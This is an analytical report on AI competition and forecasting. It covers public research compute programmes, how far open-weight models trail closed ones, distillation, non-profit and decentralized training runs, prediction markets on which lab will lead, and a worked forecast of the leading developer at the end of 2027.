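The main American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), shares computing among many small projects. Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

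That $35 million award is for operations, but if it were spent on renting H100s at $1.95 an hour, it would buy 18 million H100-hours, or about 40% of a run of GPT-5's size. Divided equally among 900 teams, those hours would give each team four H100s for seven months. The programme can therefore help ordinary academic research a lot, but it can do almost nothing to put a university at the frontier. Access is also uneven. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the country's shared academic machines.

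Switzerland concentrated its resources on one family of models instead. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on about the same amount of text.

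Apertus scored well below DeepSeek-V3 on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Part of the difference is that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The Swiss team also had other goals. It left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training, devoted about 40% of the data to languages other than English, and published its data and methods. Apertus is evidence that a public project can pay for a large training run, but that such a run isn't enough to produce a leading model.

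Other public projects have been smaller. A group of European universities and companies released EuroLLM-9B in December 2024 with European Union support. Training it took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The same month, Japan's National Institute of Informatics released a model with 172 billion parameters, trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-5.

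South Korea's government has mainly backed companies. In August 2025 it chose five teams to develop national models with public support, each led by a company. This kind of programme is likely to strengthen existing developers rather than universities.

### Should universities do something else?

Thompson told Eastwood that drug research has a natural division of labour, with universities looking for new targets and companies paying for clinical trials. AI research is harder to divide because anyone adding an ability to a system like ChatGPT has to build on the entire model. If basic research requires an expensive model, universities can't leave the expensive part to companies.

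Much useful research does not need one, however. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the computing capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, they found that papers with ten times the hardware ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. Citations don't show whether a frontier developer used an idea, but these results suggest that academics with modest equipment can influence other researchers.

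Besiroglu and colleagues would direct public computing to work that companies neglect. They suggest studying how large models work and how to make them safe, building models for neglected diseases or less common languages, and trying risky ideas that could lead to new approaches. A university could do this work without matching OpenAI's computing power.

The main objection is that someone independent has to check companies' claims. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities need enough capacity to do this without depending on the companies they examine. Thompson's practical reason is that one way to audit a model for fairness is to build another to compare it with, which takes resources.

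How much computing outsiders need to check a claim about a model depends on the claim. They can test a released model's abilities by paying for access, as Epoch AI and CAISI do. To find out whether a particular training method caused a behaviour, they may have to train several versions of a model, and small versions may not behave like a frontier model. Checking claims about unreleased models requires the developer's cooperation, however much computing the outsiders have.

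METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such cooperation. METR, which is not a university, saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they can't check.

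Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Academics could do this kind of work without a large cluster, but they would still depend on a company's permission, and Marciniak wants universities to avoid that dependence.

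## Can open projects reach the frontier?

Outsiders can study a downloadable model without a company's permission. Well-funded companies build the best of these models, which are only months behind the frontier. Volunteers and non-profits share more of their work but train much smaller models.

### Models, weights and tools

People call several different things "open source". Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI model comes with its parameters (also called weights) and detailed information about its training data. Most downloadable models now don't meet this definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

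Some volunteer and non-profit projects publish their data and code. Examples include the Pythia models from EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers; BLOOM, released in 2022 by BigScience, a large international collaboration of researchers; and the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Outsiders usually pay for the computing these projects use. Technology companies donated computing to EleutherAI, BigScience used a French public supercomputer, and Ai2 depends on grants and the fortune of its late founder, Paul Allen.

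Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models but keep most of their training data private. They pay for computing with money from investors, customers or their other businesses.

Nearly all developers, including those with closed models, use free, open-source tools such as PyTorch, which Meta created. Technology companies employ many of the engineers who maintain these tools. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes using such tools to train a model with about a trillion parameters on public computers in Europe. Developers who use free software still have to obtain the chips to run it.

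### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI uses the ECI to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It measures the delay in months before an open-weight model matches the best closed score, and the difference in points between the best open-weight and closed models at a given time. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the delay had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and that the score difference had averaged 7 points.

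That study treated two models as equal if their scores differed by less than the margin of error. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. By the same rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in July 2024. Llama scored two points lower, so it was still some months behind if the scores are compared directly.

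In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months so far that year, and by 8 points on the index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not clearly better. To allow for error, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these samples.

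This test is generous because an open-weight model can pass it even if it is probably weaker. If the open-weight model's central score has to be higher, the average delay rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The closed frontier passed that score in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, so by late May Kimi K2.6 was about six months behind. The 8-point gap also supports the longer estimate, since it equals about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

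Other tests give delays from four to ten months.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since 2023 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, allowing for error | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, central scores | 6 months |
| LessWrong analysis | May 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong analysis | May 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
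| AISI | July 2026 | hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | hacking tasks | 6–7 months |

The October 2026 estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, but only a nearly seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it has fewer of them. In its tests of open-weight models from most of 2025, AISI had found delays of six to ten months.

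### Why the gap may be larger than it looks

The difference between public and private benchmarks in the table comes from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong. For each benchmark, the analysis uses a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first reached each score to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them 4.3 months later.

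Training aimed at the public tests or test questions left in the training data could explain the difference. The ECI combines many public benchmarks, so it probably understates the gap too. The gap could be larger still in ordinary work, because closed developers have more business customers whose feedback they can use to improve their models. A comparison of released models also leaves out stronger internal ones, such as Anthropic's.

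Other errors could make the estimated delay of eight to ten months too long. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model perform worse. The private results also come from only eight benchmarks, and some of the questions weren't fully secret from closed developers.

Averages also hide large changes over time. In the LessWrong analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which a frontier developer pulls ahead with an advance, such as reasoning, until others work out how to copy it. A forecaster who measures the gap just after others have copied an advance will expect open-weight models to catch up sooner than they probably will.

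### Who makes the leading open-weight models?

The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, so the gap between open and closed models largely overlaps with the gap between China and the United States. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, but it scored 141 on the ECI, about 11 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

These companies use far more computing than the best-known volunteer project, which built BLOOM. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is 26 times as much as BLOOM but only about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5.

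The gap between open-weight models and the frontier also depends on what companies choose to release. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but Meta released Muse Spark in 2026 without its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba had also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If two or three Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the gap could grow by months without any change in what those companies can build.

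### What downloads measure

Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day per model. For most comparisons, they included only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because older models attract many automatic downloads. For example, a popular program for running models downloads a small 2022 model from Meta whenever the program's developers test their code.

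Among models created in the last year of the data, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14%. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% before late 2022.

Individuals with no listed organisation had 34% of downloads, and international or online groups had 24%. These groups often repackage other developers' models, for instance by compressing them to run on a laptop. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16% of downloads, more than DeepSeek. Crediting downloads to whoever uploaded the file therefore leaves out much of the original developer's influence.

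Downloads are a good sign of which models people want to adapt or run themselves, but a poor measure of capability. Nobody can download Claude or the main GPT models, so the best models aren't in the data. In 2025 only about a fifth of downloads were of models that generate text, and the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, compared with a trillion for Kimi K2. Download counts can also understate the use of large models, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

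Models from universities and non-profits made up about 15% of downloads of the most popular models in 2025, roughly the same as in 2022. University and non-profit models are useful to many people, even though hardly any are near the frontier.

### The leaked Google memo

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote an internal memo predicting that open-source AI would overtake both Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the author.

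Meta's LLaMA model had leaked a few weeks earlier, and hobbyists were already improving it. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts their effect. An update cost about $100, and people could build on one another's updates. Sernau expected small models, improved cheaply and often, to outpace the large models that companies kept retraining from scratch. He also expected that departing researchers would spread any secrets, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

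Sernau's main prediction has not come true. More than three years later, open-weight models still trail closed ones. Customers did pay for closed models, as Anthropic's revenue shows. The leading open-weight models came from companies that trained large new models, rather than from hobbyists adjusting older ones.

Some of the evidence in the memo was weak. Sernau cited Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters that cost $300 to train and seemed about as good as Google's Bard chatbot. GPT-4 had graded the answers, a method Sernau called suspect. Epoch AI's data suggest that such comparisons were misleading. Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model, released that July, scored 105 on the ECI, while GPT-4, released in March, scored 126.

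Sernau also called Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its model for free. Two years later, Meta fell well behind with Llama 4.

The memo was more accurate about how quickly methods would spread. Rivals reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within months. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Sernau was also partly right that developers could keep improving a model without pretraining a new one. Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet show this, although the improvement probably came from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than $100 updates.

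### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is one reason followers stay close to the frontier. A follower sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to predict them token by token. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the follower's model can learn methods that the stronger model's developer found through expensive trial and error.

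DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model and several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI compares their scores on a mathematics contest (AIME) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
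| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored fairly close to its teacher, while the smallest scored less than half as high as the teacher on both tests. Distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would be enough to make a real difference to a model's post-training.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broadly similar capability by a factor of several, but probably not ten. The formula used earlier for compute leads puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute 15 months behind at Ho and colleagues' rate of progress. If distillation reduces the compute that developer needs by a factor of four, the remaining disadvantage is 2.5-fold, or about six months. That is close to the measured gap, but the calculation may count distillation twice, because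 some of the models used to estimate the rate of progress had probably used it too.

Distillation is less useful for taking the lead, because someone has to build the teacher model first. By the time a follower has collected its answers and trained on them, the leader usually has a better model. Leaders can also keep their best models private, as Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes do, and they can distil their own models.

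Distillation could still help a follower overtake the leader indirectly. A developer that catches up with less compute has more left to test its own ideas, and a student model can surpass its teacher with further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks a breakthrough by a developer with little compute is possible but unlikely, because testing new ideas takes so much compute.

### OLMo and Marin

Ai2, a non-profit, released OLMo 3.1 in December 2025, and Stanford HAI found it comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Ai2 made it by continuing the reinforcement learning of OLMo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training on those tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $1.6 million in chip rental at the price used earlier for GPT-5.

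Epoch AI notes that OLMo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. But the largest open-weight models are much larger, and Ai2 used distillation, so some of OLMo's ability came from models that other developers had paid to train. Grok 4 is also a flattering comparison, because it was five months old by then and Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size.

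Marin, a project that started at Stanford University, began a larger non-profit run in August 2026. It is training a mixture-of-experts model that has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 11 Nvidia systems. Each system has 72 chips, and together they are equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the computing came from a gift by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori.

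At $1.95 an hour, renting that much computing for three months would cost about $8 million. Anthropic spent more than a thousand times as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

The team publishes its code, data recipes, failed experiments and training measurements as it works. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) reports that the team grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year. Before the main run, the team trained four smaller models to predict how the large one would behave. These used about 1% as much compute as the main run and revealed an instability that the team could fix in advance.

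Other researchers can check such predictions and reuse the methods, which they can't do with an ordinary open-weight release. Closed developers can also reuse the methods, and they have far more chips. The team expected to finish pretraining on 1 December, with post-training still to come, so it is too early to compare the model with its rivals.

### Training across scattered computers

Volunteers could in principle do without a data centre by pooling their chips over the internet. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training chips exchange their proposed changes to the model after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, those changes come to 144 gigabytes, which would take about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. Projects reduce the communication by having each participant train separately for many steps and then send a compressed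 summary of the changes.

The largest completed run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026. More than 70 participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). It ran on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. According to *Covenant-72B* (2026), anyone with suitable hardware could join the project, whereas the earlier INTELLECT-1 project, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model, used only approved participants.

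The usual rule gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. The table compares it with the other open projects and with GPT-5.

| Model | Who paid for the computing | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | French public funds | 3.7 × 10²³ | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | participants, in return for cryptocurrency | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| OLMo 3 | Ai2's donors and grants | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
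| Marin 535B (planned) | Huang Foundation | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 15% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. That is close to the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out more than two and a half years earlier, in July 2023, and was already well short of the frontier.

A newer project is training a larger model, with 100 billion parameters. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that the run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. This was an early pretraining run, so the model's size is weak evidence of how capable it will be.

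Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest earlier decentralized projects had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. But their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, according to Import AI (2026). If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years.

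The growth will be hard to sustain because it depends on attracting many more participants as well as on better software. With the same hardware and training time, Covenant would need nearly 10,000 participants to match GPT-5's training compute.

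## How do forecasters pick the next leader, and how well have they done?

Forecasters mainly pick the next leader by projecting each developer's computing power, asking experts, writing a scenario that follows one plausible course of events in detail, or reading the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on the result. Some combine these methods. For example, AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with its own compute projection. Prediction markets leave the clearest record because every bet has a date, a price and a rule for deciding who won.

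### How a bet on the best model pays out

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract that costs 59 cents therefore implies a probability of about 59%. Two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, run markets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026.

The winner is the company ranked first on Arena by visitors' votes. Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, a cryptocurrency wallet's copy of Kalshi's rules, adds that traders must switch off Arena's "style control", which adjusts ratings for the length and formatting of replies. With it off, a model can gain from writing long, neatly formatted answers.

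Kalshi uses a column called Rank (UB). A model's rank there is one plus the number of models whose error range lies entirely above its own. If several models share first place, the one with the highest score wins. No model's error range can lie entirely above that of the highest-scoring model, so that model always ranks first and wins any tie. The contract therefore pays on the highest score, even if the lead is a single point and well within the margin of error.

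Small differences in the rules can decide a bet. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), a betting guide that uses the exchanges' data, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time in the monthly markets for December, and Polymarket checks it at noon. Polymarket's monthly contracts cover any model from a company, while each of Kalshi's names one model. In July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed lost.

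Traders in these markets forecast a popularity ranking, which often differs from a capability ranking. Google won the August 2025 market on both exchanges, although GPT-5 had the highest ECI score that month. In early December 2026, Google was the heavy favourite to lead the popularity ranking at the end of the year, while Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of the ECI.

### Prices during 2026

The favourite to lead at the end of 2026 has changed twice. The table gives prices from Solflare, Robinhood's *Prediction markets* (a broker's price page) and Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* (a comparison site). Dates are approximate.

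| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Seller or site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | below 24% | 51% | below 24% | Solflare |
| Early April | 51% | 26% | 15% | Solflare |
| April | 45.5–51% | 29–30% | 11–14% | Robinhood |
| Mid-May | 59% | 18.5% | 17.8% | Prediction Hunt |
| Early December | 9.3% | 86.3% | 3.0% | Robinhood |

In January the second favourite was xAI, at 24%. By May its price had fallen to 7%.

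Each time, the favourite was the company already in first place on Arena. DeFi Rate lists Polymarket's winner for each of the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026. Google won the first six, Anthropic the next eight and Google the last. Betting on the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of 14 months, compared with 2 of 9 for betting on the winner from six months earlier.

Traders have been too confident that a lead will last. Kubinec's *Prediction markets* reports that in late 2025 they gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic had the best model on both dates. In January 2026, Solflare showed a 65% chance that xAI would have a top-ranked model at some point in the year and a 54% chance for OpenAI. Neither led at the end of any month through October, though either could have led briefly in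 between.

Some of these prices come from markets with very little trading. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* priced Anthropic at 67%, according to an unofficial copy, when people had traded only $11,618 in the whole market, including $1,530 on Anthropic. One person with a few hundred dollars could have moved that price. Kalshi's version deserves more weight because people had traded $3.6 million on it by mid-May. However, its five listed prices added up to 106%, and scaling them to 100% lowers Anthropic's from 59% to about 55%.

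People with inside knowledge may also be trading. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 in total by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Kalshi forbids trading on such information. If insiders trade anyway, prices should become more accurate just before a release. Insider trading should improve the accuracy of prices a year ahead much less, since an employee who knows the next launch date knows little about what rivals will have in a year.

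### The favourites for the end of 2024 and 2025

The result for 2024 depends on who judged it. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asked *Which organization will have the most intelligent publicly available AI model* (2024) and left the decision to members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Metaculus users gave OpenAI an 81% chance, Anthropic 15% and Google 3%, and Samotsvety chose OpenAI.

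Google won on Arena. OpenAI was still first on 5 December 2024, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024). According to a trader's chronology in the comments on *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position*, an experimental Gemini model took first place the next day and kept it into January. So on the same day, experts considered OpenAI the most capable developer while voters ranked it second.

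Prediction markets on who would lead in 2025 initially favoured OpenAI, but Google won. Kubinec reports that traders broadly expected OpenAI to win when Kalshi opened its market in November 2024. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* had OpenAI at 60% and Google at 16% in mid-January 2025. Google was ahead by 34% to 25% in early April and had reached 82% by mid-December. Splitting the probability equally between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in January would have given Google a 33% chance, about twice what the Manifold traders gave it.

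Prices also overreacted to news. After xAI released Grok 3, its chance of winning the year rose to 35% for two weeks in March 2025. After DeepSeek released R1, the price of a Chinese model reaching first place passed 40%, but it fell to about 2% by the end of the year.

Another problem is that asking about each developer separately can produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In mid-September 2024, users answering Metaculus' *Will a ChatGPT model be ranked #1 overall* (2024) gave ChatGPT a 79% chance of topping Arena two weeks later, which it did. On companion questions, they gave Grok 37.5%, Gemini 35% and Claude 14%. The four add up to about 165%, although more than one developer could lead only if there were a tie. After scaling the total to 100%, ChatGPT's chance was 48%. A forecast of the next leader should therefore divide 100% among all the candidates.

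Panels may be better than traders at allowing for surprises, but there is little evidence yet. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (August 2026) compared their forecasts of which company will lead a coding benchmark at the end of the year. Traders on Kalshi priced Anthropic at close to 60 cents. An eight-member panel, whose members the article does not name, gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. It also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi had not listed. If one of those companies wins, all nine of Kalshi's contracts pay nothing.

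### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projected the world's stock of AI chips and who would use them. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65 times as many, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year. The main limits on production were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Dean therefore projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

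The first of these dates has passed. Dean and Epoch AI both rate chips by their peak processing speed, so Dean's forecast can be compared with Epoch AI's later estimates. For Google, Meta and xAI, the table adds Dean's expected additions to the starting stocks. For the leading developer, Dean gave a growth rate, so the table multiplies instead.

| H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's later estimate |
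|---|---|---|
| World | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Leading developer (use) | about 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Google (ownership) | about 4 million | about 5 million |
| Meta (ownership) | about 2.7 million | about 2.3 million |
| xAI | about 1.5 million | about 0.6 million |

The forecasts for the world total and the leading developer's fleet were both within about 10%, which is very good for such a fast-growing quantity. The forecast for xAI was too high by more than a factor of two. Dean had relied on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on servers in 2025, and announced spending doesn't always turn into working chips that year. The world total is easier to predict because a few suppliers determine it, and chips that one company fails to buy usually go to another.

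Dean also expected computing power to concentrate in the leading developers, with OpenAI's share of the world's stock rising from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. At a constant percentage growth rate, the share would have been 8% at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's figures give just under 9%. Dean was less accurate about Anthropic, estimating that it had 360,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate is 209,000, and the top of its range is below 300,000.

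The growth has continued. At Dean's rate, the leading developer would have about 5.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then, enough to run 4.5 to 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the average efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. Revenue has grown faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast that the leading company would reach $50 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic reportedly passed that by July.

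None of this tested whether compute can predict which company will lead, because Dean assumed that OpenAI would still be the leader in 2027. The forecast predicted well how much computing power a leader would need, but made its largest error, on xAI, in predicting which company would have that much.

### How often do new developers appear?

In 2017 Seth Baum surveyed projects that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks, and found 45. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72. These surveys could include only organisations that already existed. The table sorts the three leaders and the ten followers from the August 2026 ranking by founding date, to show how many of them a forecaster could have named in earlier years.

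| Founded | Developers |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Nvidia |
| 2018–2020 | Z.ai |
| 2021–2025 | Anthropic, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral, xAI, Thinking Machines |

The 2017 survey could have listed five of the 13, and the 2020 survey six. Both listed DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the three current leaders, among dozens of other names. Neither could have listed the third, Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

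Seven of the 13 were founded in the six years since the second survey, so slightly more than one new developer a year joined this wider group. Only Anthropic has gone on to lead the ECI, which makes one new leader in six years, or roughly a 17% chance in any year. This rate is very rough because it rests on a single case. It also can't be used to estimate a particular start-up's odds, because the table leaves out all the start-ups that failed.

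Anthropic took about three years to become a leading developer, so the company that leads at the end of 2027 almost certainly exists already. The company that leads in 2036 may not have been founded yet.

### Missing data on training compute

Projecting capability from training compute requires figures for both from the same models. Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* but found that the public data could not support it. Costa selected 62 models with records up to August 2026, 27 closed and 35 open-weight.

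Training compute figures were available for all 35 open-weight models but missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Costa measured capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model can complete it half the time. METR had measured 26 of the closed models and none of the open-weight ones, so only seven of the 62 models had both figures.

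Costa chose the models for this purpose, so 19 out of 27 is not the rate for all closed models. Compute figures are missing for the newest and strongest models, the ones forecasters most need. A trend fitted to the models with data therefore mostly describes older and open-weight models, and applying it to the current leaders assumes that they follow the same trend. Estimates can fill some gaps, but the two published figures for GPT-4.5 differ tenfold.

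The tests also change. METR replaced the first version of its time horizon measure with a second, and Costa found that a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If a forecaster joined the two series without adjusting them, progress would seem to speed up by about a fifth when METR changed its tasks. The true figure is uncertain because only seven models have scores on both versions, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 such models.

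Most of the evidence also comes from very few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's record, so an error in its methods would affect nearly three-quarters of them. Forecasts based on the ECI have the same weakness, because Epoch AI produces both the index and most of the public estimates of training compute and chip fleets.

Even perfect data on released models would not show who truly leads, because companies also have unreleased models. Anthropic's best internal model scores seven points above Fable 5.2 on the company's own index. If that index has a scale similar to the ECI's, the lead is worth about six months of progress at the ECI's recent pace. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can say which of them has the better unreleased model.

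Governments can also affect which models are available. 商傳媒 reports that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. During the suspension, the best public model was probably weaker than Claude Fable 5.

### A worked forecast for the end of 2027

The following forecast of who will top the ECI at the end of 2027 is an illustration. Several of its numbers are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

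A forecast of the next leader first needs a resolution rule. The winner will be the developer of the model with the highest ECI score among those publicly released by 31 December 2027. The rule uses the scores Epoch AI shows on 31 January 2028, which leaves a month for late testing. If two models have the same score to one decimal place, the earlier release wins.

Next comes the record of past leaders.

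| Period | Leading developer on the ECI |
|---|---|
| March 2023 to early 2024 | OpenAI (GPT-4) |
| Mid-2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI (o1) |
| 2025 | OpenAI (five records) and Google (two) |
| June 2026 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (Fable 5.2), later joined by OpenAI |

After GPT-4's long lead ended, first place passed from one developer to another at least six times in about 32 months, or roughly once every five months. That makes the chance of a change in any month, *p*, about 0.2. If each of the other two developers is equally likely to take over, the chance that today's leader is in front *n* months from now is

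1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − 3*p*/2)ⁿ

The leading developer is still ahead 56% of the time after three months but only 34% after 13. That is close to the base rate of about a third for each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so being ahead in December 2026 gives a developer almost no advantage for December 2027. OpenAI has set the most records, which might justify giving it a slightly higher probability, but most of those records date from 2025, when Anthropic had much less computing power.

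The base rate ignores lasting advantages, so the next step measures how many months each developer is behind, once by compute and once by recent models. For compute, the forecast starts with each developer's chip fleet at the end of 2025 and assumes that Anthropic's quadrupled during 2026 while all the others tripled, in line with the growth in Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending. It then converts the differences in compute into months, using the catch-up formula and Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate of progress. No estimate has been published for any Chinese developer's fleet, so the forecast assumes that the best-equipped one has a quarter of the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents in China, including smuggled chips.

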